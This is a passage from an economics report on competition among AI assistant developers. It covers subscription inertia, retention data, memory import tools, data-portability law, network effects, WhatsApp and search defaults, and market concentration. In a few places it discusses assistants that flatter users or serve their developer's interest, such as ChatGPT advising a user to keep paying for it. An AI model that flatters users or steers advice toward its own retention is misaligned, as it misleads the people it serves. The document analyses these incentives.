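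| | Inattention | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in seller revenue | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to over 200% | 17% to 259% |
| Share of the extra revenue removed by a forced choice every six months | 45% | 48% |

On either explanation, these frictions roughly double what a seller earns from a given group of subscribers. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, citing a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. In their inattention model, the average subscriber has an 18% chance of reconsidering in an ordinary month. At that rate, someone who no longer wanted a $20 subscription would, on average, pay about $90 over four or five more months before cancelling.

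The doubling is probably an upper estimate of what sellers gain, because it holds the original set of subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues point to a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers foresee that they won't get around to cancelling, and don't subscribe.

Inertia also lets a developer profit from a shorter misreading of what users want. In the earlier example, a self-serving reading that drove away 3% of users had to last about six months for the developer to break even. If the same 3% took four and a half months longer to leave, the developer would break even in less than five months.

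Regulators can address both causes. A reminder or a required renewal would help inattentive users, and an easier cancellation process would help those who already want to leave. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule to make cancellation easier, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

### How long people keep paying for an assistant

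People who pay for an AI assistant seem to leave more readily than users of the ten services, none of which was an AI assistant. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) tracked American consumers' card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from January 2021 to April 2026. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the major providers, lower than for many other subscription products. Switching also rose around major model releases.

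The researchers take these patterns as signs of low switching costs. Their model of demand suggests that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but care much less about which company supplies it. They conclude that as assistants become closer substitutes, developers will struggle to charge much more than their costs, unless one builds a model the others can't match. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. The data come from the payments company Fiserv, which employs one of the four authors as a consultant. According to Market Business News, he says Fiserv did not direct the study.

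PNC Bank's customer data seem at first to show the opposite. CBS News reported an average AI subscription of seven months and PNC's view that these subscriptions are "getting stickier". PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reports that the number of consecutive months customers had subscribed rose from 5.9 in October 2024 to 7.5 in January 2026.

But an average of seven months is short. If one subscriber in seven left each month, only 16% would remain after a year, which is slightly below Egan and colleagues' range. The table shows what a constant monthly loss would imply.

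| Share leaving each month | Average subscription | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 7 months | 16% |
| 13.3% | 7.5 months | 18% |
| 12.6% | 8 months | 20% |
| 6.4% | 15.5 months | 45% |

Subscribers probably don't leave at a constant rate, since many people try a service briefly and others settle in. If 60% of subscribers left after two months and the rest stayed for fourteen and a half, the average stay would also be seven months, but 40% would remain after a year. The two sources are therefore compatible, and they differ mainly in what they compare the figures with. PNC asked whether people drop AI after a month or two, while Egan and colleagues asked whether a provider can count on keeping its customers.

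PNC's rising average is also weak evidence of growing loyalty. If it includes subscriptions that are still running, it will rise as the market ages, even if nobody becomes less likely to leave. It may also count a household that moves from ChatGPT to Claude without a gap as one continuous subscriber. It would then measure loyalty to AI rather than to any developer.

Other retention figures are much higher. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, from January 2025, reported that 71% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers remained after six months. The data vendor YipitData found that 80.4% of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. At that rate, 65% would still be paying after a year.

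Part of the gap probably comes from whom each source counts. YipitData started with everyone subscribed on a given day, including many who had already stayed for a year or more. Among new customers, a larger share will soon leave. A developer can therefore lose most of its new customers within a year and still have many subscribers who rarely leave. For a developer considering a self-serving reading of what users want, the number of these subscribers matters more than how often subscribers leave on average.

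If a provider's annual retention is 45% or less, it has to replace more than half of its paying customers each year. Its market then looks more like the orange juice market that Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi studied than the second period of Klemperer's model, when customers are already locked in. The provider can't treat its subscribers as captive, though it can still neglect anything that new customers don't notice.

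### Where the subscribers go

Low retention disciplines a developer most when users leave for a rival, as some do. Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial supera los 1.400* (2026) describes an analysis by Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider of payments from 14.2 million British accounts. ChatGPT's share of direct spending on AI fell from 73.5% to 52.5% between December 2025 and July 2026, while Claude's rose from 7.4% to 29.4%.

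A falling market share overstates how many people have left, because a developer can lose a large share of a fast-growing market without losing many users. Only about a fifth of new Claude subscribers had previously paid for ChatGPT and cancelled it, and about a quarter of the rise in Claude's share came from customers moving to more expensive plans. ChatGPT also still had far more paying subscribers than Claude.

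Anthropic's major releases coincided with a 39.5% rise in new sign-ups, compared with 10% in a randomly chosen period. Like the American data, this suggests that switching costs are low enough for people to move when they see a clear improvement. But a new model is about the most visible improvement a developer can make, and newspapers report it, whereas developers don't announce a slightly fairer reading of what users want.

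People who already pay for two assistants can leave one especially easily, because they don't have to start again with another. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7% paid only for Claude, 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT, about two thirds still paid for both, and about 3% paid for neither. The period includes the wave of ChatGPT cancellations in March 2026, so these figures don't reliably show which product people found better.

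### Using several assistants at once

Multihoming, or using or paying for several competing services at once, makes leaving easier because the user has already learned the alternative. It also lets her compare her main assistant with others, as ChatGPT users did when they checked its praise against answers from Claude or Gemini.

Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one provider was common but had declined as providers' capabilities expanded. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all write code and analyse images, a second subscription adds less. Yet Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, cites figures from the app-tracking firm Apptopia showing that the share of chatbot users with at least two apps rose from 5% at the end of 2023 to 20% at the end of 2025. Both trends could occur if people pay for one assistant and use the free versions of others.

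Estimates of how many people use more than one AI assistant depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users surveyed had used two or more assistants within six months, and concludes that switching costs are negligible. But the survey recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI daily. The paper also inferred low switching costs from the number of assistants people used and did not measure those costs directly.

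One of their results suggests the opposite. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain this, but so could the fact that people who were unhappy with their first assistant had often stopped using it.

According to PYMNTS's *The End of Casual AI*, power users averaged 2.9 AI platforms and light users 1.4. This gives the argument from exit some support, because the people most likely to notice that an assistant has misread what they want are also likely to be using an alternative already. A light user with one assistant is less likely to notice and has no alternative already in use.

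A developer may learn little when a subscriber moves her difficult questions to a rival but keeps paying out of inertia, because she still appears in its accounts as a satisfied customer. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) describes a woman who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together and expects to add Claude within a year. If one of the three began to misread what she wanted, she might keep paying for it long after she stopped using it.

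### What payment records leave out

Most people who use AI assistants never pay for them. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of American consumers paid one of the four companies in April 2026. KBIA reports that OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers and that OpenAI's Nick Turley expects them always to be a minority of ChatGPT's users. A free user has nothing to cancel and can leave by not coming back. Her departure costs the developer less than a subscriber's and does not appear in card records.

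Card records also miss people whose employer or university pays. The market researcher Parks Associates found that 22% of consumers in US households with internet access said they used a paid AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, several times the share in the card data. It notes that some may have had access through an employer. Others may have misremembered or paid through a channel the card data don't capture.

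Exit works differently for employees. Someone whose company has bought one assistant for all its staff may notice that it misreads what she wants, mind this, and know of a better product, but still be unable to switch. Her employer can switch, but it cares about cost, security and output, and may never hear that the assistant flatters her. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue is therefore much less exposed to the kind of exit that these studies measure.

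Payments don't show why people leave. A subscriber may have finished her thesis, lost her job, tried the product for a month or objected to what the company had done. She may not have left at all, since someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus can carry on with the free version and usually keeps the account and past chats that tie her to ChatGPT. Retention figures would still count her as lost. Low retention shows that people can easily stop paying a $20 fee, but it is much weaker evidence that they can easily leave an assistant that has built up information about them.

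### What memory adds

Leaving an assistant can become harder each month as its stored profile of the user grows. Suppose a user would need three hours to bring a new assistant up to date and values her time at $20 an hour. Switching would cost her $60, so a rival worth $5 a month more to her would take a year to make up for it. A new user with nothing to transfer would benefit from choosing the rival from the first month.

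A user who switches assistants can tell the new one in a minute that she is vegetarian and works as a nurse. She will find it harder to pass on what she has never put into words, such as how much detail she likes or which of her worries to take seriously. She may also search her old chats as she would a notebook.

A user who leaves also gives up whatever she has built with the product. KBIA describes Jim Arnold, who made a custom version of ChatGPT called Francisco to teach him Spanish and adjusted it to speak more slowly and wait longer for his replies. A rival might offer an equally good tutor, but he would have to set it up again.

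Much of the value of a user's profile is a real benefit to her, unlike a forgotten subscription, as Kapoor and colleagues argued, but it also gives the developer room to misread what she wants. If leaving means losing a profile worth $60 to her, she will put up with a self-serving reading that costs her $50.

Counting the loss of a user's profile as a cost of leaving assumes that the profile is accurate. If the assistant has wrongly concluded that she prefers quick answers, starting afresh elsewhere may be an advantage. She may find it tedious to re-explain herself to a new assistant, but in doing so she might also discover that she now wants different things from it.

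### What import tools carry across

Developers that want to attract a rival's users have a reason to make moving easier. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both promoted tools for bringing memories into Claude and Gemini. In the basic method, the user gives her old assistant a prepared prompt requesting the information it has about her, then pastes the reply into the new assistant, which adds it to its memory. Google's tool could also import a file of past chats that the user had exported from another provider.

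If such a tool cut the work of moving from three hours to fifteen minutes, moving would cost the user in the example $5, which she would recover in a month with the better rival.

A written summary transfers facts and stated preferences well, but not connected apps, custom assistants like Francisco or the tone of a particular model. It also leaves out whatever the old assistant fails to mention, and a ChatGPT user can't check for gaps because the newer memory hides part of her profile.

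The old assistant also has a conflict of interest, because its developer loses out if a good summary makes it easier for the user to leave. There is no evidence that any developer has tampered with one. But when Arnold asked ChatGPT whether his subscription was worth paying for, it told him to keep it. That may have been sound advice or simple agreeableness, but it is a reason to be careful when asking an assistant to help replace itself.

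If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded that a user likes brief answers, an accurate summary of its notes would carry the error over to Claude. She can correct the summary before she pastes it, which is easier than correcting a profile she can't see, but she would have to know which lines were wrong. Importing the chats themselves would let Claude build a new profile without relying on ChatGPT's, although it takes longer and gives another company far more of her private information.

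### The legal right to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives users a legal right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format, and to pass it on to another company. The right covers automated processing based on the user's consent or a contract with her, but not processing based on the company's own "legitimate interests". Companies normally have a month to respond, which is slow for a user who wants to switch immediately rather than plan a move.

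The most important limit on the right to data portability is that it covers only data the user has "provided". In guidance adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted this word broadly to include data from observing a person's activity, such as a search history, but not what a company infers from those data. A user's chats are therefore mostly covered, but an assistant's conclusions about her preferences probably aren't. She can request those conclusions under a separate right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply them in a form that another assistant can use.

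California's privacy law lets residents obtain the information a company has collected from them, in a portable format where technically feasible. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask what a company knows about them are also entitled to the company's inferences about them. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time portability, but only for services the European Commission has designated.

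The exclusion of inferences may do little harm to a user who is leaving because her assistant misread her, even though inferences are what make an old assistant feel familiar. She can take the evidence with her without the old provider's interpretation of it. Whether she benefits depends on the new provider, which has no legal duty to accept her file and may have its own reasons for deciding what she wants.

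## Network effects, defaults and built-in assistants

A user who exports her chats can take her history to a new assistant, but she can't take other people with her. Other people are the main reason to stay on a messaging app or a social network. These products have network effects, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Farrell and Klemperer's survey covers network effects alongside switching costs because both can lock buyers in, whether through their own earlier choices (switching costs) or through other people's (network effects).

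Suppose a messaging app's features are worth $10 a month to someone, and having all her friends on it adds $20. A rival app has better features, worth $15 to her, but none of her friends use it. She stays with the first app, even though she and her friends would each get $35 of value if they all moved together. The first app's owner could act on a self-serving interpretation of what users want that made the app worth $14 a month less to each of them, and she still wouldn't switch on her own, because the app would be worth $16 to her. Without network effects, she would already have switched to the rival for its better features.

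### Which network effects assistants have

A chatbot answers a tax question equally well whether or not the user's friends have accounts. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues on these grounds that network effects are weaker for the models behind assistants than for earlier digital platforms. The claim supports the paper's warning against early regulation of AI markets, but it seems right. A user who dislikes how ChatGPT interprets what she wants can move to Claude without persuading anyone else to switch.

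Switching assistants could become harder as people begin to use them together. If a team keeps its drafts, instructions and past decisions in a workspace run by one assistant, a member who prefers another has to persuade the team to switch or work without the shared material. Agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and buying, could also make switching harder if they worked better with agents from the same company. A common standard would remove that problem, as it did for email, where people don't need to use the same provider as their friends.

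Indirect network effects arise when an assistant's many users attract businesses, whose apps then attract more users. ICLE lists Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow among the first companies with apps inside ChatGPT, while Etsy, Shopify and Walmart sell through it. But Google has recruited the same three retailers for an open standard that lets people buy things through Gemini, so neither assistant gains much of an advantage from them.

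Smaller developers may have more trouble getting large shops to admit their agents. Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that its agent entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing. If large shops can decide which agents to admit, they have more to gain from admitting one with hundreds of millions of users.

Data feedback is a third possibility, in which more use produces more data, which improves the product and attracts still more use. ICLE accepts that such loops exist but suggests that proprietary data matter less as datasets become more abundant and developers generate synthetic ones. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate that access to Google's far larger stock of data would raise the share of Bing's results pages on which users click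 something from 23.5% to 24.8%. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest.

For a preference model, more data may help even less. A developer with ten times as many ratings can estimate more precisely which answers raters favour, but if raters favour flattery, the extra ratings won't correct that bias. The most popular assistant could therefore have the most data and still misread its users as badly as its rivals do.

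### Why people stay on platforms they would rather do without

Strong network effects can weaken the argument from exit, as social media shows. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram through experiments with American college students. The usual measure of a product's value to someone is how much money she would accept to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. This counts the fear of being left out as a benefit of the product.

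The researchers therefore asked students about two situations. In the first, students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while others kept theirs. In the second, the other participating students at their university would deactivate too, and students could either name the payment they would need or say that they would pay for this to happen. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the researchers could carry out some of these choices. The average amounts come from the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, and the last row follows from the other two.

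| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Implied cost of being off the platform while others are on it | $87 | $57 |

Students wouldn't give up TikTok for less than $59, but a TikTok executive would be wrong to conclude that they were glad the app existed. Each student's decision to stay was sensible given what the others were doing, and none of them could improve matters by leaving alone. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this, because a student who moves to a better app by herself is still missing from the one her friends use.

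The study covers students and a campus-wide break of only four weeks, which is not the same as a world without TikTok. But the two measures have opposite signs, so the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact sizes.

AI assistants could produce a milder version of this trap. A student might use one only because her classmates do and she fears falling behind, even if she would prefer that nobody had one. This would tie her to AI but not to any one developer, since Gemini would help her keep up as well as ChatGPT does. She could still switch if her assistant misread what she wanted. But subscriber counts would overstate how much people welcome the technology.

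### Paying people to try Bing

Web search is a closer comparison, since a search engine is also useful to people whose friends don't use it. Google still has about 90% of the world market. It attributes this to quality and has long said that competition is "only a click away". Allcott and colleagues tested other explanations in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension.

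In their model, a user leaves her default search engine if she is paying attention and believes the other one is enough better to justify the trouble of switching. Google's users could therefore stay because switching is a nuisance, because they wrongly think Bing is worse, or because they never consider the matter. To separate these causes, the researchers made different offers to randomly chosen groups.

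| Offer to Google users | Accepted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default, with help setting it up | – | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose a default | 58% | 33% of them kept Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later instructions | 81% | 60% of them still used Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months |

The required choice removed both the nuisance of switching and the inattention, but hardly anyone switched. When people who had used Bing for two weeks faced the same choice, about 19% of everyone who had received the $10 offer picked Bing. Using it had changed their minds, and in the exit survey 66% of those who kept Bing by choice said it was better than they had expected.

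Users remained inattentive after the two-day offer, but their inattention now favored Bing. After two weeks, about 49% of the whole group was using Bing, far more than chose it when the researchers asked. Among those who stayed until the end, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive.

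The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they paid to use it, by reversing the order of its results. Those users noticed and rated its quality lower. Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. According to the court in Google's antitrust case, the company's internal experiments likewise suggested that a significant loss of quality wouldn't cost it much revenue. These results bear directly on the deterrence threshold because they show that people can notice a worse product and mostly keep using it. However, the Bing participants were in a paid trial and may have tolerated more than they would have from a product they had picked themselves.

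The experiment is somewhat encouraging for users of AI assistants. Trying a rival is easy because most have free versions and users don't have to change a default. However, although two weeks with Bing is enough to judge its search results, users may need longer to find out whether Claude understands them better than ChatGPT does.

A technical failure at Meta produced similar evidence. It took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours on October 4, 2021, displacing whole groups of friends at once. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, reports from tracking data on panels in the United States and Spain that people who already used alternatives switched to them at roughly ten times the rate of people who didn't. The heaviest users of Meta's services were still spending a smaller share of their time on them in the four weeks after the outage. Valet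 interprets this as a sign that limited knowledge of alternatives had helped to keep them there, which fits the finding about Bing. The tenfold difference also supports the view that people who use several assistants can leave one more easily.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

A developer that also owns a popular app can put its assistant in front of people who weren't looking for one. Meta AI appears in WhatsApp as an icon, in the search bar and in group chats. The Turkish competition authority observed that users could not remove the icon, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. People could also use ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia on WhatsApp, through an interface that Meta provides for businesses.

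On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants other than its own from that interface. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026 for services already on WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) had been investigating Meta AI's place in the app since July, and in December it imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while a case continues. *The EU calls on Meta to reinstate third-party AI assistants on WhatsApp* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened its own investigation that same December and extended it to Italy on April 15, 2026.

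Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp on March 4, 2026, for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. On June 9, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), said the order would last until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. She argued that without the order, the market "could have tipped" before the Commission reached a decision.

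Meta said it would appeal the EU's order. It complained that some of the world's largest firms could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp (t3n, 2026, *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp*).

Meta's best argument is that nobody needs WhatsApp to reach a chatbot. The Independent's *EU warns Meta over blocking rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp* quotes a spokesman pointing out that people can find assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices. This is clearly true of ChatGPT, which most people use outside WhatsApp, but less so of services such as Luzia and Zapia, which ICLE describes as lacking their own distribution channels. People who have only used an assistant inside WhatsApp are also among the least likely to compare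 it with others.

MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision, reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument. But the order doesn't settle how much users depend on WhatsApp. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a regulator objecting to a first refusal of access generally has to show that the access is indispensable to competitors. The legal test is easier to meet when a company withdraws access it once gave, as Meta did.

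The ban matters for self-serving claims because it removed the easiest form of exit. Someone who disliked how Meta AI interpreted what she wanted could previously open a chat with a competitor in the same app, without installing anything or changing her habits. Leaving WhatsApp would have cut her off from her friends. She could always ignore Meta AI, but Meta would probably learn little from that, since its assistant reaches so many people who never chose it. Some of its use comes from people who tapped the nearest icon, and treating those taps as a preference for Meta AI would be an error in Meta's favor.

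### Assistants built into phones and search

Phone makers and search engines have the same advantage. Google has put generative AI into Search, Gmail and Google Docs, so people can receive AI answers without choosing to use an assistant. In an earlier case about Android phones, the European Commission found that preinstalling Google's search app and browser made users less likely to download alternatives and manufacturers less likely to offer them.

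An assistant that comes with a phone may also be able to do things that a downloaded one can't, such as reading what is on the screen or acting inside other apps. A user who prefers a rival's judgment would have to accept fewer functions to get it. The European Commission has opened a proceeding to get rival AI services access to Android features comparable to what Google's own services have, ICLE reports. The proceeding relies on the Digital Markets Act, which covers AI features inside designated large platforms but may not cover a standalone product like ChatGPT.

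The remedies in the American search case also cover AI. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Judge Amit Mehta considered generative AI both as a new source of competition and as a market where Google might repeat the tactic. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may still pay a phone maker to feature Gemini if the contract leaves room for rivals, and a December order limited default agreements to one year. Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

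Allcott and colleagues' simulations suggest which kinds of remedy would change what people use. They cover desktop search only.

| Change | Effect on market shares | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when a user first installs Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 a person per year |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen some time later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
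| Google shares its click and search data with Bing | Little change | Little change |

On these estimates, the data-sharing part of Mehta's decision would do little for Bing, though AI developers may have other uses for the data. Annual contracts give rivals more chances to bid for a place on the phone, and a winning bid would expose users to something new. The delayed choice screen does best overall because it lets people try the alternative before they decide. A phone maker could do the same with assistants, but the delay would have to be long enough for users to learn how well each one infers what they want.

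### Whether new assistants take users from old ones

None of this has yet produced a market with a single assistant. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, examined worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that leading models took users directly from one another. The paper describes three strategies that work side by side: ChatGPT's very large user base, Gemini's distribution through Google's products, and Claude's smaller user base with higher revenue per user.

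Claude's growth suggests that the market may not tip towards one company. If network effects were strong, we would expect growth to go mostly to the largest assistant, and a newcomer would struggle to find users. Claude also grew without a phone, a search engine or a messaging app behind it, which weakens the case that built-in assistants will crowd out the rest.

The argument that exit disciplines developers depends on users leaving an assistant that misreads them. A launch that brings new people into the market gives them a choice, but it doesn't penalize a developer whose existing users stay. The timing of a launch is also weak evidence that it brought those people in, because developers may release models when interest in AI is already rising.

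App-store data can also miss departures. If someone downloads Claude and gradually stops opening ChatGPT, the category gains one download and loses none. The card payments that Egan and colleagues studied do show more switching around major releases. Both findings could be right if a small group of subscribers switches developers while a much larger group starts using assistants for the first time.

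Growth on that scale can keep the developer from noticing that a misreading has driven users away. If an assistant has 1,000 users, loses 30 because of a self-serving reading and gains 80 newcomers in the same month, its managers see 50 more users than before. They can't tell from the total that anyone has left unless they also compare people who got the change with people who didn't.

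## How many developers there are and how much their assistants differ

When an assistant misreads what a user wants, she needs a better one to switch to. Whether she has one depends on how many developers there are and how many of their assistants misread her in the same way.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500.

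The market for consumer assistants is still concentrated, though less than at the end of 2025. In the British payment records that Datta, Lambert and Schneider analysed, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was above 5,400 in December. By July 2026, ChatGPT had 52.5% of direct spending on AI and Claude had 29.4%, so the HHI was between about 3,600 and 3,950, depending on how the other developers divided the rest. A market split equally among fewer than three firms would be as concentrated. The July figure leaves out free users, whom Google and Meta can reach through their own products.

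*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures for business use, though they are older. It covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to hundreds of models. During 2025, the largest developer held between 25% and 50% of usage at any time, and the second largest held 15% to 30%. Usage was more concentrated within particular tasks than overall, with an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. These shares may not hold for businesses in general, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and nearly half of their recent usage was programming.

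Few companies compete at the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by their results on a set of tests. In early September 2026, it placed a model from Anthropic first and one from OpenAI second, and Meta was the third-ranked developer. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

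### Rivalry over capability and price

These few companies compete hard. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch counts changes by model, so some of them may be a developer overtaking its own best model.

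Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The difference in scores is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Price competition is also evident, but uneven. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the prices of most closed models never changed after launch, and their successors often launched at similar prices.

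Customers moved quickly to new models. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them had been released yet in February. But some of this switching was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected.

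Businesses also try several models more often than they rely on several. Among customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those customers still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a business could use several models from the same developer.

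### Whether this rivalry extends to reading users

None of this shows that developers compete over how well they infer what users want. The tests behind these rankings mostly have right answers, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that runs. The Artificial Analysis index that Demirer and colleagues used includes a test of following instructions, but explicit instructions leave little to infer.

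The tested model may also differ from the one users get. Epoch's tables list GLM-5.2 at a "max" setting and Gemini 3.5 Flash at "high", which appear to control thinking time. A developer could earn a high score at such a setting and still give users a default that costs less to run, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they cut thinking time in early 2026.

Some evidence suggests that customers value things benchmarks don't measure. Many kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released the higher-scoring Claude 4 Sonnet, and no single model led in every kind of work. These customers may have cared how well each model's responses matched what they wanted. However, a company that builds software on a model can write its own instructions and test the results before committing to the model, which few ChatGPT users do.

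A lead in capability can protect a developer that misreads what users want. Suppose the best assistant is worth 10 units a month more to a user than its nearest rival, and its developer then adopts a self-serving practice that makes it worth 4 units less to her. She stays, because a rival without the practice is still 6 units worse. Seven weeks later, another developer takes the lead by the same margin and adopts the same practice. She switches and is better off, but she still loses 4 units to the practice. A rival can win her by dropping the practice only if the gap in capability is worth less than 4 units to her, so close races protect her better than frequent changes of leader.

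### When firms exchange dissatisfied customers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described a market in which customers achieve nothing by leaving, because every firm's product has the same fault. Dissatisfied customers of each firm switch to the others, looking for a product without the fault. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so none sees its revenue fall, and competition has much the same effect as collusion. Competition may suit the firms better than a monopoly would, because customers who are busy trying other brands are not complaining.

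Suppose two developers each have 1,000 users, with the earlier figures of an $8 monthly margin per user and a $1 gain from a self-serving reading. Both adopt the reading, and 30% of each developer's users leave because of it, almost three times the deterrence threshold of 11%. If all of those users switch to the other developer, each developer still has 1,000 users and earns $9,000 a month instead of $8,000.

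The exchange continues only while both developers keep up the practice. If one dropped it, that developer would keep its own 1,000 users, attract 300 of its rival's and earn $10,400 instead of the $9,000 it makes now. But if only 3% of users minded enough to move, it would have 1,030 users and earn $8,240, which is less than it makes by carrying on.

In general, with a margin of m and a gain of g per user, dropping a practice that all rivals share pays if the share of their users who would move is above

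(g/m) × (the developer's own users ÷ its rivals' users)

The threshold depends heavily on the developer's size. If ChatGPT and Claude had shares of users equal to their shares of British spending in July 2026, and these invented margins applied to both, ChatGPT's developer would need about 14% of everyone else's users to switch to it, and Claude's would need about 5%. A developer with a twentieth of the market would need less than 1%. Concentration therefore helps a shared fault persist, and small developers have the most reason to correct it. The calculation overstates their incentive, because it assumes that everyone who minds the practice finds the one developer without it.

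### Shared and opposed biases

The market alignment condition from Collina and colleagues, that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own, makes it possible to say more exactly when a fault is shared in the way that Hirschman feared. Suppose that each provider wants what she wants, plus an extra amount b whenever she keeps talking to an assistant. The weighted average of their aims then overvalues talking by

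w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_kb_k

Since no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1, this weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest b. If every provider gives some positive weight to keeping her engaged, every such average does too. Collina and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their definition. The version in their follow-up paper allows different weights for each user, which doesn't help if every provider gains from every user's extra time.

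In one example, a user has received an answer and must decide whether to stop or ask for more. Half the time, more useful information remains, but only the assistants can detect this. Providers 1 and 2 sell advertising and gain from longer conversations, while Provider 3 charges a flat fee and loses money on each extra reply.

| Value to | Stopping | Continuing, nothing left to learn | Continuing, more to learn |
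|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Provider 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Provider 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Provider 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

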